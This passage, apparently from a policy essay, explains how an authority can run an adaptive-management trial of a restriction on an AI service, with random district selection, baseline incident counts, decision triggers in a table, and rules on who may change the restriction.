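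Nadeau and colleagues suggest designing experiments with the people affected, who may then need to agree only on the goals and not on which measure is best. Participation does not guarantee learning, though. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters writes that many groups helped choose California's marine reserves, but few showed any interest in the monitoring needed to find out whether the reserves worked.

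An authority can also reduce the unfairness directly. It can choose trial districts by lot so that nobody can push the risk onto the least powerful, and it can compensate people who are harmed. Neither measure would justify a trial that risks grave harm.

### A plan for a restriction already in force

An authority that has no baseline can start recording one now. Every week, it should count sessions, harmful incidents and refusals of ordinary requests, and store a random sample of conversations, with privacy protections, so that reviewers can later apply one definition to all of them. It should also note the date of every model update, change in enforcement and burst of publicity, and ask the company to preserve the current model and its filters. Before anyone looks at the new figures, each adviser should write down what they expect to happen if the restriction is lifted in some districts.

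The authority should then keep a comparison group. If some districts or users are still outside the restriction, it should extend the rule to only some of them at first, such as a randomly chosen half, and count incidents the same way in both groups. If the restriction already covers everyone, the authority can lift or tighten it in randomly chosen districts, provided this is safe. A company that improved its filter for all users at once would ruin the comparison, so the authority needs advance notice of such changes.

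It should next agree on the results that would change its decision. Suppose the authority in the invented region thinks the restriction is worth its burden if it prevents at least 1.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions. It might adopt these triggers for a three-month trial in ten of the twenty districts:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval for the harm added by lifting is above 1.5 | Restore the restriction in all districts and review it in a year |
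| The whole interval is below 1.5 | Lift the restriction in the other districts, a few at a time |
| The interval includes 1.5 | Extend the trial once by three months, then follow the best estimate |
| The trial districts exceed 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions in any month | Restore the restriction immediately |
| Monitoring stops for more than two weeks | Restore the restriction until it resumes |

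The earlier trial in this region estimated that lifting the restriction added 2.5 incidents, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.9. Under these rules the authority would extend the trial. If the estimate was still 2.5 after the extension, the authority would keep the restriction even if the interval still included 1.5. It has to choose a policy, and the best estimate is a better guide than the habit of leaving things as they are. The extension has a limit because an authority could otherwise cite uncertainty to avoid ever deciding.

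Finally, the authority should settle who may change the restriction. Restoring it is more urgent than lifting it, so a duty officer might be allowed to restore it within hours, while only the head of the authority could lift it. Johnson and Pine would have officials make the decision, affected groups advise on objectives, and scientists predict results without recommending a policy. They also want a trained analyst with no stake in the outcome to run the process. For a company's safeguard, the analyst should not belong to the team that built it. Money for monitoring should come from the same budget as the restriction and last as long as the trial.

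Staff will leave before some of these decisions are due, so Johnson and Pine recommend a written record of the objectives, predictions, actions, results and the reasons for each change. If someone alters a trigger after the trial has begun, the record should show who did it, when, and whether they had already seen the results.
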